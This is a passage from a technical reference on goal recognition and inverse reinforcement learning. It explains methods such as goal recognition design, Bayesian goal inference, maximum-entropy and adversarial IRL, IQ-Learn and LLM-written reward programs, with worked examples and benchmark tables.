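| 1 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.5 |

The agent, the behaviour model and the number of bits are the same in both columns. Only the layout differs, and it determines how soon the agent's behaviour reveals its goal.

The observer's assumptions also affect her confidence. If she had at first thought −3 nine times as likely as +3, her probability for +3 would have been only 0.45 after one step to the right and 0.86 after two. If she had assumed a more erratic agent, with λ = 2, it would have been 0.73 after one step instead of 0.88. On this line, errors in these assumptions have little effect after a few more steps. They matter more when she has to act early, for example to predict a driver's destination from the first few turns of a trip.

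### How soon the layout gives a goal away

Researchers in automated planning call this task *goal recognition*, and some of them study the layout itself. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) asked how long an agent can hide its goal in a given environment, and how to change the environment to shorten that time. Their measure, *worst case distinctiveness*, is the length of the longest initial path that optimal routes to two different goals can share. It is 0 for the line with goals at −3 and +3, and 3 for the line with goals at +3 and +5.

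Their main example is an airport with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic and one for international flights. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before she has to turn left or right, so the measure is 4. A single well-placed barrier reduces it to 0, meaning that her first step reveals which gate she is heading for, without lengthening the shortest route to either gate. The mud in the café grid of the earlier sections works similarly. Without it, a first step to B would be consistent with walking to either the bench or the café.

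Keren and colleagues compute the measure by adding an imaginary second agent, because there are often far too many optimal paths to the goals to list them all. Both agents start in the same place and head for different goals, and each move they make together has a slightly lower cost than two separate moves. A planner that minimises the total cost keeps them together as long as possible, and the number of moves before they part is the measure. The discount must be small enough that neither agent leaves its own shortest route to get it. With more than two goals, the planner solves one such problem for each pair of goals and takes the largest answer.

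Redesign helps less often than the airport example suggests. Keren and colleagues searched four sets of benchmark problems for actions they could remove without making any goal harder to reach. They found an improvement in 47% of the problems in one grid domain, 21% in another, 14% in a delivery domain and 9% in a domain about stacking blocks. In the first three domains, these improvements shortened the ambiguous stretch by more than three steps on average.

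The measure is a guarantee only if agents take optimal paths, actions always succeed and the observer sees every move. Later work relaxes the first two conditions. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al.) extends the analysis to agents that stray from the best path, on purpose or by mistake. *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems* (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, 2017) covers actions with random outcomes. Even the original measure lets an observer check, before recording any behaviour, whether she could learn the goal in time to use it.

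### Whether people infer goals this way

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning against human judgment. They drew on experiments by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others, in which infants under a year old expected a moving shape to take the most efficient path to its goal, even after the surroundings changed. Sixteen adults watched short animations of a dot in a room 17 squares wide and nine high. Goals A and B were in the two right-hand corners, goal C was in one of four places, and a wall extended up from the bottom edge. The viewers were told that the dot was a member of an intelligent alien species. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

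In some displays the wall was solid, and in others it had a gap. When the dot went around a solid wall, viewers rated A and B about equally likely, because that was the shortest way to either corner. When it took the same path around a wall with a gap, they rated B, the lower corner, much less likely, because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. To conclude this, viewers have to work out what the agent would have done if B were its goal, which is step 3 of the procedure.

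Baker and colleagues compared three versions of inverse planning with a simple rule of thumb, H. In M1 the agent has one goal throughout, in M2 the goal can change after any move, and in M3 the agent may visit one subgoal on the way. H uses only the latest move, selecting the goal the dot moved towards. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human ratings, calculated with a procedure that guards against overfitting.

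| Model | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| M2, the goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| M3, one subgoal allowed | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| H, latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

H does so well because most of the paths clearly head towards one goal, and any sensible model gets those right. A correlation of 0.97 is therefore weak evidence for planning. Better evidence comes from the displays with a gap, at the moment when the dot has just cleared the wall and its latest moves fit A and B equally. Viewers who had seen it go around the gap rated A nearly twice as likely as B. All three planning models also rated A higher, while H rated the two about the same. One move later, when the dot turned towards B, viewers switched to B at once, but M1 failed to do so because it still gave more weight to the earlier moves.

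In the second experiment, 16 people saw a whole path and judged which goal the dot was pursuing at an earlier point. M1 and M3 were bound to do badly because each assigns a single final goal to the whole path, so its answer is the same at every point. Their low scores show that people are willing to explain a path by a change of goal. That possibility also matters when checking a behaviour model against data.

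All these figures measure agreement with people, not accuracy. A model that made the same mistakes as the viewers would score perfectly.

### Copying how someone reaches each goal

Inverse planning can go wrong when the planner leaves out the agent's habits. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the example of a person who leaves home either for a grocery store to the northeast or for work to the southeast. She can reach the store equally fast by going north or east first, but she always goes north first because that way leads through a park. Suppose she sets off to the east. If the planner counts only travel time, this move is equally good for both destinations, but someone who knew her habit would infer that she is going to work.

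GRAIL replaces the planning step with imitation. For each candidate goal, it learns one policy from recordings of the actor pursuing that goal. It then compares each policy's actions with the new, unfinished path and picks the goal whose policy has the smallest mean squared difference. Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of learning the policies: behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation (which trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the actor's) and an adversarial form of inverse reinforcement learning. Their baseline learned to reach each goal by trial and error, without recordings of the actor.

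They reproduced the park example on a small grid with two goals and gave each method the first 20% to 40% of a path. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a method is right when it names a goal with the share of that goal's cases it identifies. All three versions of GRAIL scored 1, and the baseline scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The simulated actor always went north first for one goal and east first for the other, so the test was easy for any method that had data on this habit.

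The other grid tests are more informative. In some, the actor took the shortest path, and in others it made needless turns before every action.

| Actor | Goals | Share of path seen | Trial-and-error baseline | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Needless turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
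| Needless turns | 4 | 30% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Needless turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The third version of GRAIL scored slightly below adversarial imitation in every row. Each figure is an average over only ten recognition tasks, with standard deviations as high as 0.34, so the small differences mean little. Still, the results fit a plausible pattern in which knowing the actor's habits helps most when the actor behaves oddly and there are many goals to tell apart, while the baseline is as good or better when there are two goals and little observed behaviour. On a simulated robot arm with noisy movements and four possible targets, Elhadad and colleagues report gains of up to 0.4 when only 2% of each movement was observed.

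However, GRAIL needs recordings for every goal, each labelled with the correct goal, and Elhadad and colleagues tested it only with fixed dynamics. A policy copied from recordings, like GRAIL's, would also miss a new shortcut that a planner would find.

### Why passing through a place proves little

The more goals an agent might be pursuing, the more carefully they must be compared. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) let any state be the goal. They warn that the state an agent visits most is often not its goal, since that state may simply be hard to avoid.

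Suppose a house allows ten different walks of equal length. Nine of them pass through the hall, and one of those nine also enters the study. An observer sees the walk that passes through both. She considers two goals, the hall and the study, each worth a reward of 2 to a walker who wants it. The observed walk earns 2 under either goal, so its reward cannot separate them. For a maximum-entropy walker, however, the probability of a walk is

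P(walk | g) = exp(reward of the walk under g) / Z(g)

where Z(g) is the sum of the same exponential over all ten walks. Z is 9e² + 1 = 67.5 for the hall and e² + 9 = 16.4 for the study. Someone who wanted the hall would take this particular walk 11% of the time, and someone who wanted the study would take it 45% of the time. With equal priors, the posterior for the study is 0.80.

The five-step procedure includes this correction because the probabilities of the moves in each state sum to one. A method that uses only the states the demonstrator visited can omit it. Wantlin and colleagues prove that one such method, the forward-backward representation, can mistake one demonstrator's policy for another's even if it has learned an optimal policy for every reward.

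Z is hard to compute in a large environment, so Wantlin and colleagues train a network to predict the goal directly from a path. Training needs no demonstrations. The agent sets itself a goal, preferring states it has rarely visited, and tries to reach it. Each attempt becomes a labelled example for the network, because the agent knows which goal it was pursuing. Later the agent receives a single demonstration, infers the goal and runs its own policy for reaching it. Wantlin and colleagues also state the formula above for random dynamics. Kim and colleagues' uniformly random world shows that the formula can fail there, but a network trained on real attempts does not depend on it.

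They tested the method on simulated robots that walk, reach or push, with 2,000 goals, and measured how much of the demonstrator's reward the imitator earned. The method outperformed the forward-backward method throughout and came close to the demonstrator on the reaching task. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the demonstrators had learned with a closely related algorithm and so behaved much as the method assumes. A further test partly addresses this problem by using demonstrators that had learned with a different algorithm to run forward, jump or flip, rather than to reach a place. The method still imitated them better than its rivals did, once a goal could include the body's velocity as well as its position. Wantlin and colleagues acknowledge that not every reward can be expressed as a state to reach.

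### When the true goal is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidate goals, even if they all fit the behaviour badly. For example, the agent on the earlier line with candidate goals at −3 and +3 might really be going to +8. After it takes three steps to the right, the posterior for +3 is 0.998. If the observer assumes that an agent stops at its goal, a fourth step to the right rules out +3 and gives −3 a probability of 1, even though the agent is moving away from it.

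The observer could have noticed the error by checking the likelihood. An agent heading for −3 takes four steps to the right in a row about twice in 10,000 attempts. One remedy is to add a candidate called "something else", under which left and right are equally likely, and give it a prior of 0.01. After three steps, this candidate takes less than half a percent of the probability away from +3. After the fourth, its posterior is 0.86. This shows the observer that her list is wrong, but not where the agent is going. Elhadad and colleagues leave unknown goals to future work, as does most research on goal recognition.

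A list of places also fails if the goal is to visit several of them in order. Suppose the agent on the line has an errand at +2 before it goes to −3. After two steps the observer is 98% sure that the goal is +3. By the time the agent reaches −3, the observer has changed her mind, but she has treated the two steps to +2 as mistakes and would not expect the errand next time. She can list whole sequences instead, but each sequence needs its own plan, and four kinds of place and five visits give 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences, or ten bits.

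Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a reward for single states does badly on a task with ordered stages. A simulated aircraft had to visit areas of buildings, trees, barrels and stones in that order and then return to an area of buildings. Their method infers the stages of the task and adds the current stage to the state, so visiting buildings can be rewarded at the start and the end but not in between. They compared it with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which has no memory, and with a version that records which kinds of area the aircraft has already visited. On ten new maps, the policy from their method completed the task 96% of the time, compared with 11% for the version with the record and 0.3% for the one without memory. They attribute the 11% to the second visit to buildings, which a yes-or-no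 record for each kind of area cannot represent. On a simpler task, the version with the record succeeded 93% of the time and their method 95%.

Their method proposed sequences, a demonstrator carried them out, and feedback from the environment showed whether each one completed the task. An observer with only recordings of successful trips would not learn which other orders also succeed.

### Goals written as programs

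More recent work replaces the list of places with a list of small programs. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to invent goals for a game in which the player launches a ball by choosing its power and angle. One participant gave 10 points for landing in a basket and 2 for breaking a box. The researchers turned each goal into a program that scores any shot. Since a shot has only 100 possible powers and 360 angles, they could score every shot under every goal. They then converted the scores into choice probabilities and applied Bayes' rule to a handful of recorded attempts. These goals are much richer than places on a map, but the observer still has to pick from a fixed set, drawn from the 354 goals people invented.

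*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) generates candidate goals instead of choosing from a fixed set. Given one to three demonstrations of a robot task, a vision-language model (a network that takes images as well as text) writes candidate goals as short Python programs. Each program converts a scene into a list of goals, ordered subgoals and constraints, such as putting the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. A planner scores how sensible the demonstration would be if the program described its goal. The vision-language model then uses the scores to revise its candidates.

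The score depends on what else the demonstrator could have done. A detour is evidence for a subgoal only if a more direct plan would have been better without that subgoal. Constraints need the same correction as the hall and the study. Suppose a demonstrator keeps a mug upright while moving it to a coaster, and only one in twenty of the efficient ways to move it there keeps it upright. The demonstration is then 20 times as likely under "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright" as under "put the mug on the coaster". If nearly all efficient movements keep the mug upright, the demonstration is almost no evidence of whether the demonstrator cares about keeping it upright.

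In a two-dimensional test with 25 spatial tasks, programs inferred from three demonstrations succeeded in new scenes 58.9% of the time, compared with 22.4% for a language model that revised its guesses without the planner's scores. With one demonstration, the success rates were 30.4% and 18.7%. When the tasks also involved conditions or counting, the rates with three demonstrations were 24.0% and 14.5%. On a real robot arm with four long tasks, the method recovered the right program for three, while the versions without the planner's scores recovered none. Zandonati and colleagues also found that the robot's planned behaviour in new scenes was correct 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Part of the shortfall came from cluttered scenes where the planner failed even with the right program.

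Four tasks are too few to estimate how often the method would find the right goal in an ordinary kitchen. The comparison does show that proposing goals and testing them are separate jobs, and that a language model without the planner tested them poorly. The method can also miss a goal that the language model never proposes or that the planner cannot represent. In these experiments, the planner's only actions were moving, picking up and placing objects.

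### What a correct goal leaves open

Even an observer who is certain of the goal, and right about it, does not know how the agent weighs risk, time or side effects on the way, because she supplied those weights herself when she planned. In the line example, she assumed a penalty of 1 per step, and Baker and colleagues assumed penalties proportional to distance.

Two people drive to the same station by different roads. The first driver's road always takes 15 minutes. The second driver's road takes 10 minutes nine times in ten and 40 minutes otherwise, which averages 13 minutes. The first driver accepts a trip that is two minutes longer on average to avoid a long delay. Goal inference returns the same answer for both drivers. A taxi service that knew only their destination could not tell which road either of them would want, or whether they would mind a shortcut past a school. Programs with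 constraints can capture more than the destination, but they represent a constraint as a rule that the agent either has or lacks. For example, knowing that someone kept a mug upright does not show how much longer she would have walked to avoid a spill.

The observer could also add such trade-offs to the list. In the café grid, two destinations and ten levels of dislike for mud make 20 candidates, or 4.3 bits. But many of these levels predict the same muddy route for an optimal walker, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the prior until a change such as the footbridge makes their predictions differ.

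## Choosing a method for recovering a reward

If the observer needs the reward and her checks suggest that behaviour can reveal enough of it, she then has to choose a method. Most methods predict behaviour from a candidate reward and adjust the reward until the predictions match the demonstrations. How a method computes these predictions mostly determines how much data and computing time it needs. Its rule for choosing among rewards that fit equally well can change which reward it recovers.

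### Wide margins and matched features

Ng and Russell's algorithms assume a strictly optimal agent. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a list R with one number per state. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and Pₐ the matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The state values under the observed policy are (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, and the policy is optimal exactly when

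(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from the Bellman equation, the recursion that defines Q. The condition means that no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state than the observed action does.

Because the condition is linear in R, an observer can search for a suitable reward by linear programming. The first algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* maximises the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, summed over all states, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. It requires knowing the dynamics and the policy in every state. The second and third algorithms represent the reward as a weighted sum of features instead of a list of values for each state, and the third works from demonstrations.

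The café grid shows how strongly such a rule can affect the answer, even for the same walker. Suppose the observer knows everything except m, the walker's dislike of mud, whose true value is 1. If she knows the optimal move in every cell, the gaps add up to 5.51 + 0.9m, so maximising the margin gives m = 1.71, the largest value consistent with those moves. If she adds a size penalty of more than 0.9 per unit of m, the answer drops to 0. If she has seen only the walk from A to B to C and counts only the gaps at A and B, they add up to 3.61 − m, and the answer is 0 even without a penalty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), calls the margin a secondary objective, one of several that researchers have added to obtain a single reward.

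Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng took a different approach in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and tried to match the expert's performance without necessarily finding her weights:

1. Add up the discounted features along each demonstration, and average these totals over the demonstrations.
2. Start with any policy and compute its expected feature totals.
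3. Find the weights, in a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy so far by the widest margin.
4. Stop if that margin is small enough.
5. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 3.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies has nearly the same feature totals as the expert. If the two vectors of totals are within ε of each other, the returns are also within ε under any weights of length at most 1, including the expert's unknown weights. The observer therefore gets behaviour about as good as the expert's. But she can't infer the expert's trade-offs from the last weights, because they are only those that best separated the expert from the earlier policies.

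### Maximum entropy

Many policies can have the same feature totals as the expert. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a reason for this choice. If an adversary picked the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, the maximum-entropy distribution would have the smallest expected log loss, a standard measure of prediction error.

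The resulting policy is that of a soft-optimal agent, and the multipliers that enforce the match are its feature weights. Fitting those weights amounts to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. When λ is 1, the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to raise the likelihood, is

gradient = observed feature totals − expected feature totals

This formula also appears in econirl's *IRL Identification Boundaries*, part of the documentation of a software package that covers estimators from both economics and machine learning. The algorithm repeats four steps:

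1. For the current weights, solve the Bellman equation to get the soft-optimal policy.
2. Follow that policy forwards from the starting states to compute how often it visits each state and action, and so its expected feature totals.
3. Subtract these from the observed totals.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction of the difference.

Suppose the walker at A chooses a route to the café and follows it, crossing the mud on 67 of 100 walks. If the observer starts with m = 0, the model predicts 85 muddy walks. The gradient for mud is 0.67 − 0.85 = −0.18, so the weight on mud, −m, has to fall. A step of size 1 raises m to 0.18, and the prediction drops to 82 muddy walks. Further steps bring m to 1, where the prediction matches the data.

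The method returns weights for the features on the observer's list. If the list leaves out something the agent cares about, the other weights may absorb part of its effect. The method also needs the dynamics and has to solve a planning problem after every change to the weights. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in one sweep of the basic solution method is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. That is about 20,000 operations for an 8 by 8 grid with five actions. If six variables with ten values each describe the state, there are a million states, and a sweep with five actions takes about five trillion operations unless each action can lead to only a few states.

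### Why random outcomes need the causal form

Ziebart's first version assigns probabilities to whole paths. When each action has only one possible outcome, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, as in the example of the hall and the study. The entropy of paths comes partly from the agent's choices and partly from the environment's transitions. With deterministic dynamics, the transitions add no entropy, so maximising the entropy of paths is the same as maximising the entropy of choices. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two versions of the method are identical in this case.

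The two versions differ when the dynamics are random. Suppose a traveller can take a ferry, which always lands at the same pier, or a bus, which stops at one of two equally good places with equal probability. If the traveller has no preference, the path version assigns equal probability to the three possible paths, so it predicts that the traveller takes the bus two times in three. An observer who uses this version and sees an even split would wrongly conclude that the traveller dislikes the bus by log 2, or about 0.69. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this extra credit for the environment's randomness "bonus entropy".

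Multiplying each path's probability by the chance of its transitions removes that error but leaves another. Suppose the bus is worth 2 if the traffic is light and −2 if it is heavy, with equal probability, and the ferry is always worth 0. The adjusted formula, which Kim and colleagues described as a common misconception, predicts that the traveller takes the bus 79% of the time and finds light traffic on 98% of those trips, as if she could choose the traffic.

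*Maximum causal entropy* counts only the entropy of the agent's choices, given what it knows when it makes them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses "causal" to mean that each action depends on past and present states, not on future ones. The agent averages over the possible next states before it compares its actions, so the traveller takes the bus half the time in both examples. The path version is good enough for a road map on which each turn has a predictable result, but an observer who models other drivers' unpredictable movements needs the causal version.

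### A distribution over rewards

The methods so far return a single reward, even when the data support many. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007 to apply Bayes' rule to rewards instead. The observer gives each reward a prior probability and assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent. She then draws rewards from the posterior by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk through the possible rewards:

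1. Start with a reward, solve for its optimal Q, and compute the probability of the demonstrated actions.
2. Propose a small change to the reward and solve again.
3. Accept the change if it raises the product of prior and likelihood. Otherwise, accept it with probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old one.
4. Record the current reward, changed or not, and repeat thousands of times.

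Suppose the observer of the café walker thinks m is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. After one muddy walk, the posterior probabilities are 44%, 34% and 22%. After 100 walks, 67 of them muddy, the probability that m = 1 is above 99.9%.

More data cannot narrow the posterior in the directions that shaping leaves free, where it depends only on the prior. Choosing a neutral prior is difficult. Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 makes some optimal policies more probable than others before the observer has seen any behaviour.

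The random walk is also slow because each proposal requires planning. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning a distribution over Q. A neural network produces a mean and a spread for the optimal Q of each state and action, and numbers that determine how these values vary together. The Bellman equation then converts Q into a reward in one step, as the action's value minus the discounted value of the next state. This requires the maximum of several uncertain values, which the method approximates with a normal distribution. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions probable and keep the rewards close to the prior.

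The method was tested on 100 random 8 by 8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each per grid, so the data covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of cells, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast Bayesian method. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, plans based on the method's average reward estimate scored 71. Plans from a slower method that samples the true posterior scored 75, and plans from AVRIL scored −22.

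On larger tasks, the method's policies were about as good as those of methods that return a single reward. After learning the Atari game Pong from 20 recordings of the screen, it scored 19.7, compared with 20.0 for IQ-Learn (described below) and 19.1 for behavioural cloning. On Space Invaders, the three methods scored 701, 740 and 597, respectively. The method's uncertainty estimates can also guide data collection. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, Bajgar and colleagues used them to choose where the expert should start the next demonstration, and the learner improved much faster than with random starts.

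### Adversarial methods

Generative adversarial imitation learning (*GAIL*), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two networks against each other. The *discriminator* estimates the probability D(s, a) that a step came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner's policy gets a higher reward when the discriminator rates its steps as more likely to be the expert's. The method needs no features and no formula for the dynamics, but the learner has to practise in the environment or a simulator.

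GAIL returns a policy rather than a reward. An optimal discriminator's log odds for a step equal the logarithm of the expert's frequency of taking that step divided by the learner's. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so it no longer favours any action.

That paper's own method, *AIRL*, builds the policy into the discriminator:

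D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / ( exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s) )

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g is meant to be the reward, and h a potential that absorbs any shaping. Training goes as follows:

1. Let the current policy act, and record its steps.
2. Train the discriminator to separate these steps from the expert's.
3. Compute log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, and use it as the learner's reward.
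4. Improve the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeat.

When the policy matches the expert's, D is again one half, which now implies f = log π. With λ = 1, log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the *advantage* of the action, so AIRL has learned the advantage. Whether it has also learned the reward depends on whether f can be split in only one way.

Suppose the true reward r depends only on the state and every action has a certain outcome. Then

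g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Let Δ = h − V. Every other term in the difference between the two sides depends only on s, so Δ must have the same value at all states the agent can reach in one move from s. If pairs of states that can be reached in one move from the same state link the whole environment, Δ is a constant c. Then h = V + c and g = r + (1 − γ)c, so AIRL has recovered the reward up to a constant. The grid met this linking condition with a stay action but not without one.

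econirl lists what can go wrong. If g may depend on the action, it can absorb shaping again. If outcomes are random, f varies with the state the agent happens to reach, while the advantage does not. For example, when a walker on ice tries to go right, f gives one score if she succeeds and another if she slips. The argument also assumes that the two networks have finished training and reached an exact equilibrium.

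On small random environments with 16 states and four actions, AIRL recovered the true reward when g depended only on the state, even though the environments had random transitions, which the proof does not cover. When g could depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped reward instead.

Restricting g to the state can also make imitation worse. With 50 demonstrations on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 without the restriction and 892 with it, compared with 1,643 for GAIL and 1,811 for the expert. These scores don't measure whether AIRL's rewards still work when the dynamics change.

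### Learning Q first

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, train a single network. Since Q determines a soft-optimal policy, and Q and the dynamics together determine the reward, they search over Q alone. With λ = 1, V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, b)), and the network maximises

average over expert steps of [r − r²/(4α)] − (1 − γ) · average of V at the start, where r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

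The first average increases the rewards of the expert's steps. The last term keeps the network from increasing the value of everything at once. The squared term discourages large rewards, with α setting how strongly. The algorithm is short:

1. Sample recorded steps, each with a state, an action and the next state.
2. Compute V and r from the current Q.
3. Change Q to increase the objective. If the actions are continuous, also move a separate policy network towards the one that Q implies.
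4. After training, read off r for any recorded or simulated step.

IQ-Learn uses the recorded next states instead of a model of the dynamics, so it can learn from recordings alone or also practise in the environment. It imitates well from little data. When trained on a single demonstration in which a simulated humanoid robot scored 5,313, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 and GAIL scored 233.

The reward it returns is less certain. econirl shows that adding any function of the state to Q leaves the fit to the policy unchanged, so only the squared term determines which shaped version of the reward is returned. In the café grid, if the walker almost always takes the muddy route, that term favours rewards close to zero along that route. The shaped table at the start of this reference had such rewards along the walk, and the café no longer stood out. Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between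 learned and true rewards on a hopping robot, but they list as a limitation that these rewards depend on the dynamics.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove the alternation between improving the reward and improving the policy. Their method is for continuous actions, such as how hard to push. They start by training a *diffusion policy*, which turns random noise into expert-like actions in small steps. In doing so, it learns the slope of log π, the direction in which an action would become more probable. For a soft-optimal agent, that slope is proportional to the slope of Q, just as ratios of probabilities give differences in Q when the actions are discrete. Three stages follow:

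1. Fit a Q whose slopes match and which ranks each expert action above slightly altered ones, then estimate V from it.
2. Estimate an offset for each state, because slopes do not determine the level of Q. The method prefers offsets that make the implied rewards small, and requires a value of zero where an episode has ended. It then estimates V again.
3. Train a reward network to equal Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

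The table shows their results for PointMaze, where a ball moves through a maze, and Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm does household tasks. The hours include time spent training the diffusion policy. The correlations are with the true reward on the same states and actions.

| Task | Hours | Fastest rival, hours | Correlation | Best rival's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 0.43 | 1.38 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
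| PointMaze, medium | 1.07 | 2.65 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| PointMaze, large | 1.80 | 3.05 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Franka Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

In most settings, agents trained on the recovered rewards also did best or nearly best at the tasks. The gain in speed is clearer than the gain in accuracy, since IQ-Learn's average correlation over the four tasks in the table and two others was 0.53, far below the 0.99 on the hopping robot.

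The offset in stage 2 is the free number per state that Cao and colleagues identified. Leaving it out made the results worse on every task. However, the demonstrations do not determine it, so a high correlation on these benchmarks does not guarantee a high correlation elsewhere. The method also did worse with half or a quarter of the demonstrations. It needs no practice in the environment during training, but it does need recordings of a second, simpler policy acting there.

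### Rewards written as code

A neural reward is hard to inspect. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward as a Python program:

1. Show the model recordings of an expert and of random behaviour, and ask for several programs that score states.
2. Rate each program by how well it separates expert states from the others, using AIRL's training objective.
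3. Give the model a program together with states that it scored badly, ask for a revision, and keep the best programs. Repeat.
4. If necessary, train an agent on the best program, add its recordings to the non-expert examples, and revise again.

The comparison of GRACE and GAIL used BabyAI, a set of small worlds of rooms, doors and objects. GRACE had eight expert recordings per task, and GAIL had 2,000. The table gives the success rates of agents trained on each method's reward.

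| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

In these tasks, an episode ends on success, and only the last state of each expert recording counted as an expert state. The program therefore had to distinguish successful states from other states, which is closer to inferring a goal than to measuring trade-offs. A program that scores every successful state above every other state gets the maximum result, even if the scores themselves are very inaccurate.

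Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on four simulated robots. It did better than AIRL on an ant-like robot, scoring 5,707 or 6,085, depending on the language model, against AIRL's 4,308. It did worse on the humanoid, scoring 5,809 or 5,921 against AIRL's 6,512. They suggest that language models do poorly with the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's state. GRACE needed about 2,000 calls to a language model for each robot, but it gives the observer a reward that she can read, correct and partly reuse in other tasks.

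### The centre of the feasible set

An observer who has no good reason to prefer one reward could keep the whole feasible reward set, but she still needs a plan in order to act. A plan for the worst reward in the set is cautious but generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli plan for the average reward instead.

The feasible set has no average as it stands because it is unbounded, so they limit the values and advantages that a reward may produce. They choose limits that give every policy of interest the same volume of rewards, which avoids the bias of the uniform prior. The average, or *centroid*, then has a simple formula for each behaviour model, up to rescaling:

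| Behaviour model | Centroid reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 if the expert takes a there, 0 if not |
| Maximum causal entropy | log π(a \| s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π(a \| s) − log of the largest probability in s |

To estimate the last two, the observer counts how often the expert takes each action in each state, raises very small frequencies to a minimum so that the logarithm is defined, and takes logarithms. For the optimal agent, she only records which actions the expert took. She needs no features, dynamics or planning until she uses the result. Halving the error of a logarithmic centroid takes about four times as many demonstrations.

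The middle formula is the log-policy reward that Cao and colleagues' theorem gives when v is zero everywhere. Planning with it favours the expert's usual moves, which Lazzati and Metelli confirmed in simulations. They learned centroids from an expert on a 10 by 10 grid, then planned with them on a second grid where the arrow actions moved the agent the opposite way. The agent tried to repeat the expert's actions in the cells she had visited, whereas an expert who cared only about reaching a place would have pressed the opposite arrows. Averaging over the feasible set is a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing else, but it gives behaviour closer to imitation than to the pursuit of a goal.

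### A comparison on an 8 by 8 grid

Few published tests include both the economists' estimators and the newer methods, but econirl's *Gridworld navigation* does. It simulates 500 agents for 20 steps each on an 8 by 8 grid with five actions. The agents all start in the top-left corner and walk to a goal in the bottom-right, so there is little or no data on cells far from the usual paths.

Two of the estimators come from economics. *Nested fixed point*, used in Rust's bus study, solves the Bellman equation accurately for each trial set of weights and searches for the weights with the highest likelihood. The *conditional choice probability* estimator first estimates how often agents choose each action, then finds weights that explain these frequencies, using an equation similar to the one behind the rank test. The table gives the distance between the estimated and true action probabilities,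 where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

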